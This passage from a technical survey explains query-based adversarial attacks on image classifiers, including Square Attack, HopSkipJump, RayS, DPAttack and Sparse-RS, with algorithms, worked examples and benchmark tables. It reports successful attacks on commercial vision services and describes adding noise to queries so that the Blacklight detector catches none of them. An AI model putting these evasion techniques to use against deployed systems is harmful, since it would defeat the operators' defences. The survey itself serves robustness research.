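| Bandit, ℓ∞ (ε = 0.05) | 96.6%, 957, 218 | 98.6%, 727, 136 | 98.0%, 394, 36 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0%, 471, 95 | 99.9%, 129, 39 | 99.7%, 95, 43 |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.7%, 197, 24 | 100%, 73, 11 | 100%, 31, 1 |
| Bandit, ℓ2 (ε = 5) | 90.2%, 1,486, 660 | 93.2%, 939, 392 | 89.8%, 511, 196 |
| SimBA, ℓ2 | 64.5%, 651, 564 | 87.3%, 582, 467 | 92.1%, 452, 360 |
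| Square, ℓ2 | 92.9%, 1,100, 385 | 99.3%, 616, 170 | 99.2%, 377, 109 |

The bandit attack does slightly better here than in its original paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in its code. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before any search had taken place.

In ℓ2, SimBA has a lower mean query count than Square Attack on two networks, but only because SimBA fails on the harder images and the mean excludes them. On the Inception-v3 images where all three ℓ2 attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

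In targeted ℓ2 attacks on Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 4,584 queries, compared with 25,341 for the bandit attack. In a later benchmark, Zheng and colleagues ranked Square Attack first among score-based attacks that use random search, though MCG, which also uses surrogate models, did best overall.

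### Beating attacks that see the gradient

In several tests, Square Attack matched or beat white-box attacks, even though it used only scores. Two of the targets were MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples, which many researchers had attacked with full access. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the strongest earlier attack had reduced the robust accuracy of one network to 88.13% and the other to 93.33%. Square Attack reduced them to 88.25% and 92.58%, so it was slightly weaker than the earlier best on the first network and stronger on the second. It used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or a million queries, per image.

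In other cases, a single run of Square Attack beat PGD with many restarts. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the first of these networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD with 100 random restarts left a robust accuracy of 59.8%, and Square Attack left 16.7%. Against logit squeezing, a defence that keeps the scores small, robust accuracy on MNIST was 70.6% after a single run of PGD, 5.0% after PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% after Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, however, PGD with 100 restarts was stronger against this defence, leaving 1.7% compared with Square Attack's 7.2%.

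These models show gradient masking, which hinders PGD but not Square Attack, because Square Attack never uses gradients. For this reason, it became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

### The price of a minimal perturbation

Square Attack solves the fixed-budget problem. Like PGD, it has to run again with other budgets to find a minimal perturbation.

These runs take more queries as ε falls. On ResNet-50, the mean rose from 73 queries at ε = 0.05 (12.75 brightness levels) to 652 at four levels. Failed runs take the most queries because they use the whole limit.

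Suppose an image's minimal perturbation is three brightness levels, and the attacker starts at 16 levels and searches for the smallest whole number that works. A power law through the two measured means gives a rough estimate of how many queries the other successful runs take.

| Budget in brightness levels | Result | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | success | 50 |
| 8 | success | 180 |
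| 4 | success | 650 |
| 2 | failure | 10,000 |
| 3 | success | 1,100 |

The total is about 12,000 queries, more than 160 times the average for an attack at ε = 0.05. This is probably an underestimate, since an image takes more queries than average when the budget is close to the minimum for that image. If three levels had also failed, the total would have been about 21,000.

The attacker could lower the query limit, but then more runs would fail even though an adversarial example exists. When Cinà and colleagues turned gradient-based fixed-budget attacks into minimal-norm ones, they split 2,000 queries across ten search steps, or 200 per step. On ResNet-50 at four brightness levels, Square Attack's median was 213 queries. With 200, it would miss roughly half of the adversarial examples that it can find with 10,000, unless compressing its schedule made it find them faster, and each miss would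 inflate the resulting norm.

### Learning what to propose

Square Attack's schedule of square sizes and its uniform choice of colours are designed by hand. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced them with two small neural networks that choose the size and colour of each square. The networks take as input how far the attack has progressed and how often recent proposals have succeeded. Yatsura and colleagues trained them on a single CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients they could compute, then used them to attack other classifiers without access to those classifiers' gradients.

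The learned controller keeps the squares large for longer when they are succeeding, and it picks black and white more often than other colours. At 500 queries, it lowered measured robust accuracy across 16 robust CIFAR-10 models by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-made schedules. At 5,000 queries the gain was only 0.4 points, so learning the proposals mainly speeds the attack up. The gains were much larger in targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, where after 2,500 queries the learned version had failed on 27.8% of images, compared with 62.5% for the original.

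*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, an attack that learns from scratch on each image. Its actor holds a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation and draws proposals from them. Its critic, a network with six hidden units, learns from past queries to predict how far a proposal will lower the margin. After every query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, using the critic's gradient to improve the actor. These updates require no queries, so RIBA replaces some queries with computation on the attacker's own machine.

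Krone and colleagues compared it with SimBA and Square Attack, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Each cell again gives the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

| Target | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8%, 233, 116 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 84.8%, 1,567, 1,021 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
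| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4%, 1,154, 690 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

RIBA's clearest advantage is on the CIFAR-10 network, which is also the one Krone and colleagues used to tune the attack's settings. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed fewer queries for most images, but on the hardest 5% RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779.

ViT-B/16 is a transformer, so unlike a convolutional network, it doesn't slide small filters across the image. Square Attack's median on it is three times its median on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues suggest that the striped start, designed for convolutional networks, suits transformers less well. That is plausible for the easy images, where the stripes would otherwise fool the network almost at once. The squares still seem to work, because Square Attack's mean on the transformer is slightly lower than on Inception-v3 and about a third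 lower than RIBA's.

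## Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump: searching with labels only

Square Attack keeps changes that lower the margin, but many deployed systems return only the predicted class. An attacker then cannot tell whether a change has helped until the label flips.

### A loss without a slope

If the attacker replaces the scores in the Carlini–Wagner penalty with labels, the penalty has only two values, one for a correct label and one for a wrong one. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, point out that this makes it a step function, flat everywhere except at the decision boundary. In the linear example with margin 5 and weights (3, 4), no perturbation shorter than 1 changes the label, so an attacker who compared nearby points, as NES does, would measure a slope of zero in every direction.

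Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the image can flip them. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however little it resembles the original, and search for the boundary from there. Zheng and colleagues note that score-based attacks usually start instead from an image that the model still classifies correctly.

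### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective attack of this kind for networks on the scale of ImageNet. Boundary Attack walks randomly along the decision boundary while moving closer to the original image:

1. Start from random noise that the model does not assign to the original's class. (A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class.)
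2. Take a sideways step in a random direction. Its length is a fraction a of the current distance to the original, and a projection keeps that distance unchanged.
3. Query the model. If the label is correct again, discard the proposal and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, move inwards by a fraction b of the distance to the original and query again. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and discard it if not.

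In the linear example, suppose the attack starts from the perturbation (−3, 0), with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. In two dimensions, a sideways step can only go clockwise or counterclockwise around a circle.

| Proposal | Label after sideways step | Label after inward step | Perturbation kept | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | (−2.23, −0.89) | 2.40 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | (−1.92, 0) | 1.92 |
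| 3 | correct | not tried | (−1.92, 0) | 1.92 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | (−1.43, −0.57) | 1.54 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | (−0.89, −0.85) | 1.23 |
| 6 | wrong | correct | (−0.89, −0.85) | 1.23 |

After the fifth proposal, a 20% inward step would shorten the perturbation to 0.98, below the minimum of 1, so every further proposal would fail unless b became smaller.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways steps, and if about half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts b in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps. As the image approaches the nearest point on its part of the boundary, b shrinks towards zero and the attack stops.

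Boundary Attack is a minimal-norm attack by construction, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a size limit or tune a penalty weight. Each image it keeps is adversarial and closer to the original than the last, so the attacker can stop at any time. The attack can still end at a local minimum. Ten runs on one image led to two different perturbations of similar size.

Brendel and colleagues reported the median squared change per pixel value. The table converts their results to ℓ2 sizes, assuming the usual 224-by-224 input for ResNet-50.

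| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The Boundary Attack used only labels but found perturbations about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model. However, on ResNet-50 it took about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini–Wagner took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool took 44 passes in all.

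Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works against defensive distillation. Distillation raised the attack's median perturbation from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brand names and one that recognizes celebrities. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but for most images the typical change per pixel value was about 8 to 25 brightness levels, which left slightly noticeable noise in some of them.

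### HopSkipJump

When Boundary Attack discards a proposal, it also discards what the label revealed about the boundary's position. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of label to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. On the boundary, this is also the direction of the margin's gradient. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Use a binary search on the line between the current misclassified image and the original to find a point very close to the boundary, on the misclassified side.
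2. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and query the model a small distance ρ along each. Set φᵢ = 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. With φ̄ as the average of these values, estimate the normal as

   n = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)·uᵢ.

3. Step along n, which points into the misclassified region. The first step length to try is D/√t, where D is the distance to the original and t is the iteration number. Halve it until the label is wrong.

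In the linear example, a binary search from (−3, 0) towards the original stops at about (−1.67, 0). Suppose the attacker then probes along (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), the two directions from the NES example. (HopSkipJump would first scale them to length 1.) The first probe raises the margin and gets a correct label, while the second lowers it and gets a wrong one. The estimated normal therefore points along −(1, 0.5) + (1, −1) = (0, −1.5). Its cosine with the true normal is 0.8, compared with 0.98 for NES, which uses the sizes of the changes. A step of length 1.67 in the estimated direction leads to (−1.67, −1.67), and the next binary search shortens the perturbation to (−0.71, −0.71). Its size is then 1.01, 1% above the minimum.

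If the boundary is flat and the starting point lies exactly on it, the calculation used for NES gives an approximate cosine of

√(B/(B + πd/2)).

For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 label-only probes give a gradient estimate with an expected cosine similarity of about 0.14 to the true gradient, slightly higher than the 0.13 that NES gets from 100 queries. A label contains less information than a slope, but NES needs two queries per direction. HopSkipJump needs only one because it probes from the boundary, where the margin is zero.

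This requires the attacker to find the boundary very precisely. A random probe of length ρ moves only about ρ/√d along the normal, so if the starting point is much further from the boundary than that, almost every probe gets the same label. HopSkipJump sets ρ = D/d and continues the binary search until the remaining gap is at most D/d^1.5, about the distance a probe moves along the normal. For a 224-by-224 colour image this takes about 26 queries. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise that remains when one label is more common than the other.

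B starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t, so 1,000 queries allow about five iterations on ImageNet and 20,000 allow about forty. Chen and colleagues proved that the updates converge to a point where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, but the proof assumes exact gradients and a smooth margin. They also proved that the average estimate approaches the true normal as ρ shrinks.

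### What the queries bought

Chen and colleagues compared the label-only attacks of the time at equal query counts. OPT, by Cheng, Le and colleagues, searches over directions. Each cell lists the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Target | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.14, 5.45, 1.50 | 6.79, 3.76, 2.07 | 2.46, 1.67, 1.48 |
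| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2.78, 2.34, 0.27 | 2.07, 0.77, 0.29 | 0.56, 0.21, 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 36.86, 31.95, 2.71 | 33.60, 13.91, 5.26 | 9.75, 2.30, 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, targeted | 87.49, 82.91, 40.92 | 84.38, 71.83, 53.78 | 71.99, 38.79, 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000, but its targeted perturbations were still large after 20,000 queries. Targeted attacks start from an arbitrary image of the target class, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a bad starting image can trap them in a poor local minimum.

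Perturbation sizes from different papers are hard to compare. On ResNet-50, the Carlini–Wagner attack has a median perturbation size of about 0.18 in the Boundary Attack paper, but an average of 1.94 in the OPT paper. Averages give more weight to difficult images than medians do, and the papers used different copies of the network, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

### The same walk with true gradients

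Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, kept the idea of walking along the boundary but gave the attacker full access to the model. This is the Brendel–Bethge attack that Pintor and colleagues compared with FMN. From a misclassified image, it uses a binary search of up to ten steps to find the boundary. At each later point z it computes the margin M(z) and its gradient g, and then chooses the step s that solves

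minimise ‖z + s − x‖ₚ subject to M(z) + g·s = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and z + s ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Under the linear approximation, the first condition places the new point on the boundary. The second limits the step to a region where that approximation should hold. In the linear example, one step reaches the exact minimum, (−0.6, −0.8), if r is large enough.

The gradient replaces the step of HopSkipJump that uses the most queries, estimating the normal to the decision boundary. One backward pass gives the exact normal, while a label-only attacker on CIFAR-10 would need about 20,000 probes to get an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it. The attack can also use the margin to measure how far the point has drifted from the boundary and correct its position without another binary search. Brendel and colleagues found that the ℓ2 version came close to its final result in about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner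 often needed several hundred.

It also found smaller perturbations, though the gain depended on the network. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, the median ℓ2 size was 1.15, against 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.59 for DDN. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, the three attacks were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable near the boundary than around the clean image, where Carlini–Wagner starts, which would explain the large gain on MNIST. Because the attack uses gradients, it is vulnerable to gradient masking, unlike Boundary Attack.

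These results are the best from five runs at each of many settings, but the attack is fairly easy to tune. Changing the best step limit by a factor of 100 reduced performance by less than 15%, while changing Carlini–Wagner's learning rate by a factor of 10 reduced that attack's performance by almost 50%.

### Searching over directions

OPT turns the label-only problem into one where the attacker can estimate a gradient. For any direction v, let R(v) be the distance from the original image to the boundary along v. In the linear example, R is 1.67 along (−1, 0), 1.01 along (−1, −1) and 1 along (−3, −4). R usually changes smoothly with direction, even though the label jumps, so the attacker can estimate R's gradient from small random changes to v, much as NES does with scores.

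Each measurement of R takes a binary search, and OPT averages over 20 random changes for each gradient estimate. On ResNet-50, OPT's average perturbation was 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for Boundary Attack after about 123,000. OPT also works on models without gradients. Cheng and colleagues used it to fool gradient-boosted decision trees, on which gradient-based attacks fail even when the attacker has full access to the model.

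*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced most of the binary searches with single queries. To find out whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker tries it at the current distance R(v). If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is further away. Sign-OPT combines 200 random changes, adding those that bring the boundary closer and subtracting the others, and turns v toward the result. After 30,000 queries on ResNet-50, its average perturbation was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for Boundary Attack.

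Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump used similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising because both make small random changes at the boundary and weight them by the resulting labels.

Cheng and colleagues also proved a bound on the size of R's gradient after T steps with Q random changes per step. The bound is proportional to √(d/T) + d/√Q. The second term does not shrink as the attack runs longer, and for CIFAR-10 with Q = 200 it is 217 before any constant factor. The theorem is therefore of little use for understanding the attack at the settings used in practice.

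### RayS: flipping signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only directions made of +1s and −1s, the same form that Square Attack's ℓ∞ perturbations take. It starts with all +1s and flips the signs of one block at a time, first the whole image, then halves, quarters and smaller blocks. For each flip, it first queries the model along the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the flip cannot help, and RayS drops it after one query. Otherwise, RayS finds the new, shorter distance by binary search.

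The four-pixel example from Square Attack, with weights (3, 2, −1, −2) and margin 5, illustrates the search when pixel values have no limits. Brightening all four pixels raises the margin, so it never causes an error. Flipping all the signs causes an error at size 2.5. Flipping the first two signs back does not cause an error at that size, so the search flips the last two instead. This gives (−1, −1, +1, +1), which causes an error at size 0.625, the true ℓ∞ minimum.

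RayS has no step sizes to tune. On a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.8% of images, compared with 36.0% for Sign-OPT and 19.9% for HopSkipJump. Sign-OPT was designed for ℓ2, which partly explains its low rate. RayS averaged 574 queries, while Square Attack, which uses the network's output scores, averaged 73 at the same budget on the same type of network.

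RayS also showed that some defences were weaker than they had appeared. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation, robust accuracy was 75.3% under PGD but only 46.9% under RayS. On a network with standard adversarial training, PGD was the stronger attack, with robust accuracy at 50.6% under PGD and 54.0% under RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that when two images both fail to cause an error, the loss can be an unreliable measure of which is closer to causing one. RayS avoids this problem by comparing distances to the boundary.

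### Attacks with very few queries

*ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries by comparing two directions at an approximate boundary distance instead of measuring each distance exactly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which keeps this kind of comparison but chooses a better starting direction and better blocks to flip.

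Their theory treats sign flipping as a way to approximate the gradient's signs, which FGSM computes directly. The first theorem concerns blind guessing. To have an even chance of finding a sign pattern whose cosine with a CIFAR-10 gradient is at least 0.1, about 15 trillion random patterns are enough. A normal approximation lowers this to about 50 million, which is still far too many. A second theorem covers the block-by-block search of RayS and gives

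(signs of the gradient)·(final direction) ≥ (‖∇L‖₁/G)·(1 − w),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, G is an upper limit on its largest component, and w adds up the errors from choosing imperfect blocks, relative to ‖∇L‖₁. The search thus recovers much of the gradient's sign pattern if it chooses good blocks. The theorem does not show that it will, and if w exceeds 1 the bound is negative and has no force.

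DPAttack builds its starting direction from the image itself, without any queries:

1. Divide the image into small blocks, such as 8 by 8 pixels, and split each block into spatial frequencies.
2. Measure how much each frequency varies between blocks.
3. Draw random noise with the same variation, convert it back to pixels and keep only the signs.

Networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. On ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.518 along the RayS start. DPAttack also tries a second start based on coloured squares and uses whichever of the two starts is better.

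The search then treats each run of equal signs as a unit and flips groups of these units. With 8-by-8 blocks, this reduces about 150,000 pixel values to about 11,000 units. Liu and colleagues prove that, after any number of queries, the direction this search finds agrees on average with the gradient's signs at least as well as the direction found by repeated halving. The proof assumes that neighbouring gradient values tend to share a sign and that the starting direction is already slightly better than chance.

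They tested the attacks on 200 ImageNet images per setting, using a ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's lead is largest with the fewest queries, which suggests that much of the lead comes from the starting direction. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries. By 200 queries, the lead over ADBA had fallen to four percentage points, or eight images.

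The gains were smaller on networks trained on adversarial examples. With 1,000 queries, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% and 48.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. On CIFAR-10, all four rates were between 20% and 22.5%.

Commercial services were much easier targets. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on every image tested against Google Cloud Vision, with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. On Tencent's service the rates were 75% and 33%. The Blacklight defence, which looks for series of similar queries, detected 76.5% of DPAttack's runs. Adding random noise to the queries reduced the detection rate to zero, and the attack then succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries.

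*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up ray search's optimisation over directions, and *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on ray search for targeted attacks.

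## Attacks that change few pixels: both families on one problem

An ℓ0 attack changes only a few pixels but can give them any valid colour. Gradients seem useless for this because the derivative of the ℓ0 size, the number of changed pixels, is either zero or undefined. The count stays the same while a changed pixel moves further from its original value, and it drops by one when the pixel returns there. Random search seems more natural because it can propose sets of pixels directly. But an attacker who can change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets to choose from, before choosing any colours.

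### Pixels and components

Some papers count changed pixels, while others count changed components, meaning the separate red, green and blue values. A perturbation of 24 components changes at most 24 pixels, so it also satisfies a 24-pixel budget. But a perturbation of 24 pixels can change up to 72 components, so it may not satisfy a 24-component budget.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran the same random search with a limit on changed pixels and with a limit on changed components. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks, changing 24 pixels raised the error rate to 85.7%, while changing 24 components raised it to 63.4%. On a network trained on ℓ1 attacks, the rates were 81.0% and 38.3%. Attack sizes measured in pixels therefore shouldn't be ranked together with sizes measured in components.

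### The one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel in an image. They used differential evolution, a stochastic method that improves a population of candidates by combining them. The attack needs the model's class probabilities but not its gradients. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.

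1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each candidate, pick three members of the population at random, a, b and c, and form the child a + 0.5·(b − c).
3. Query the model with the child. Keep the child if it does better than the candidate, and keep the candidate otherwise. In a targeted attack, better means a higher probability for the target class.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, or stop early once the probability passes a set threshold.

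Suppose a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), b = (20, 8, 250, 90, 10) and c = (14, 6, 150, 50, 30). The child is (13, 13, 250, 60, 20), a reddish pixel near a's position. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences b − c shrink, so the search takes smaller steps without a schedule. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign where standard differential evolution has a minus. It is probably a misprint, since adding b and c would soon push the children out of the image.)

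The table shows the share of images for which the attack changed the label to any other class.

| Test | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, differential evolution | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, random one-pixel changes | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Original CIFAR-10, differential evolution | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The Kaggle test set includes rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images, and Su and colleagues also attacked images in it that the networks already misclassified. On the original test set they attacked only correctly classified images, a rule *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also follows. On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16.0% of 150 images.

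Differential evolution used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the Kaggle CIFAR-10 images. Trying each of the eight extreme colours (every channel at its minimum or maximum) at every pixel would take only 8,192, although differential evolution can also find intermediate colours. Its advantage is clearer on ImageNet, where it averaged 25,600 queries and the full sweep would take about 412,000.

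### Sparse-RS: swapping pixels at random

Sparse-RS applies the kind of random search used by Square Attack to the choice of pixels. For a budget of k pixels, it works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours, and replace them with the same number of new pixels in random extreme colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if the margin falls, and undo it otherwise.
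4. Repeat until the model errs or the queries run out, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Every proposal changes exactly k pixels, so the attack never has to repair a perturbation that exceeds the limit. When the limit applies to colour components rather than whole pixels, the attack treats each colour value as a separate grey pixel.

As an example, take four grey pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier with weights (3, 2, −1, −2) and a margin of 2.2. The attacker can change two pixels.

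| Query | Proposal | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pixels 2 and 3 black | 1.7 | starting point |
| 2 | replace pixel 3 with pixel 1, white | 2.7 | discard |
| 3 | replace pixel 3 with pixel 4, white | 0.2 | keep |
| 4 | replace pixel 2 with pixel 1, black | −0.3 | keep and stop |

Croce and colleagues analysed the search on a linear model with d components that are each either on or off. If the attack swaps one component per query, the expected number of queries to find k components that all rank among the m most useful is

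(d − k)·k·Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

An ImageNet image has 150,528 components. By this formula, random search takes about 6,800 queries to find 50 that all rank in the top 5,000, and about 12 million to find exactly the best 50. An attacker could measure every component separately in about 150,000 queries. Random search is therefore efficient when many different sets of pixels would fool the model, but not when only the best set would.

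In practice, many sets of pixels seem to work. Croce and colleagues attacked two ordinary ImageNet networks by changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, using up to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD projected onto the pixel budget | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| The same attack with estimated gradients | black-box | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

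These post-attack error rates include images that the network misclassified from the start. With a budget of 50 components, Sparse-RS had a much smaller lead over the best white-box attack, PDPGD. Sparse-RS reached 92.8% and 88.8%, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD.

Gradient attacks did better when the attacker could repaint one square patch anywhere in the image. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, a white-box attack succeeded on 98.3% of images on VGG, compared with 87.8% for the patch version of Sparse-RS. The attacker has to choose only one location for a patch, so the main task is optimising its colours. This suggests that the gradient attacks of the time struggled with the ℓ0 problem because they had to choose scattered pixels.

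### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed components with a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce:

ℓ̂0(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

A term is 0 for an unchanged component and approaches 1 when the change is much larger than √σ. The table shows the calculation for δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0.01, 0), which has a true ℓ0 size of 3.

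| σ | Term for 0.3 | Term for −0.4 | Term for 0.01 | Term for 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.615 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.090 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.091 | 0 | 2.074 |

The smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count, and its slope also pushes towards sparse perturbations. The derivative of a term is 2σδᵢ/(δᵢ² + σ)². At σ = 0.001 this is 16.5 for the change of 0.01 and only 0.07 for the change of 0.3, so gradient descent removes the small change and barely affects the large one. At σ = 0.1 the derivatives are 0.2 and 1.7, so descent would shrink the large change first.

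The attack minimises

ℓ̂0(δ)/d + max(M(x + δ), 0) + (1 if the classifier is still right).

The middle term is the Carlini–Wagner penalty, but there is no weight c to search for. Dividing by d keeps the size term between 0 and 1. The final term has no gradient. Once the classifier misclassifies the input, only the size term remains.

Gradient descent on a smooth function tends to leave many components close to zero without making them exactly zero, and each of these still counts as a change. The attack therefore sets every component smaller than a threshold τ to zero. Each iteration does the following:

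1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute value.
2. Take a step of size η against it and clip the pixels to their valid range.
3. Set to zero every component of δ whose absolute value is below τ.
4. Reduce η on a cosine schedule.
5. Raise τ by 0.01·η if the image is now adversarial, and lower it by the same amount if not.
6. Store the perturbation if it is adversarial and changes fewer components than the best one so far.

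The defaults are σ = 0.001 and initial values of η = 1 and τ = 0.3. Suppose that later η is 0.1, τ is still 0.3, and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) causes an error. The scaled gradient is about (1, −0.43), so the step leads to (0.2, −0.36) and the threshold removes the first component. If the image is still adversarial, the attack has found a one-component perturbation, and τ rises by about 0.001 to test whether more components can be removed. If the classifier is right again, τ falls by that amount, and the margin's gradient directs the next step back towards an error.

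The exact value of σ matters little. In the appendix to the preprint *σ-zero* (2024), the median perturbation changed 12 or 13 components on one CIFAR-10 network for every σ from 0.01 down to 10⁻⁷, probably because of the scaling in step 1. For changes much larger than √σ, the derivative is about 2σ/δᵢ³, so dividing by the largest derivative cancels σ.

Cinà and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 components. With a fixed threshold the median was still 32, and without the scaled gradient it was 65. Without any threshold it was 3,070 of the 3,072 components, so the smooth function alone did not produce sparse perturbations. Every version kept the smooth function, so these tests don't show how well the threshold would work without it.

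### Gradients against random search

Cinà and colleagues first compared σ-zero with other white-box attacks, giving each 1,000 steps. The table lists the median number of changed components and the average time per image.

| Network | FMN | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 29, 0.2 s | 19, 0.8 s | 16, 0.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 26, 0.6 s | 16, 4.7 s | 11, 0.7 s |
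| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ1 attacks | 52, 0.2 s | 34, 5.3 s | 32, 0.4 s |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12, 0.7 s | 7, 232 s | 5, 1.2 s |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT transformer | 58, 4.3 s | 31, 178 s | 23, 5.7 s |

All three attacks eventually found an adversarial example for every image on these networks. Images that the network already misclassified count as size 0 in the medians, which lowers the ImageNet figures in particular. With only 100 steps, σ-zero's advantage over Brendel–Bethge disappeared on several CIFAR-10 networks. On the network trained on ℓ1 attacks, Brendel–Bethge's median was 37 and σ-zero's was 43, though σ-zero was ten times faster.

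In the comparison of σ-zero with Sparse-RS, each attack could change at most k components, and σ-zero stopped as soon as it found an adversarial example within that budget. Sparse-RS got twice as many steps because it makes no backward passes. Each table cell gives the success rate of Sparse-RS followed by that of σ-zero.

| Network | k | 2,000 passes | 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
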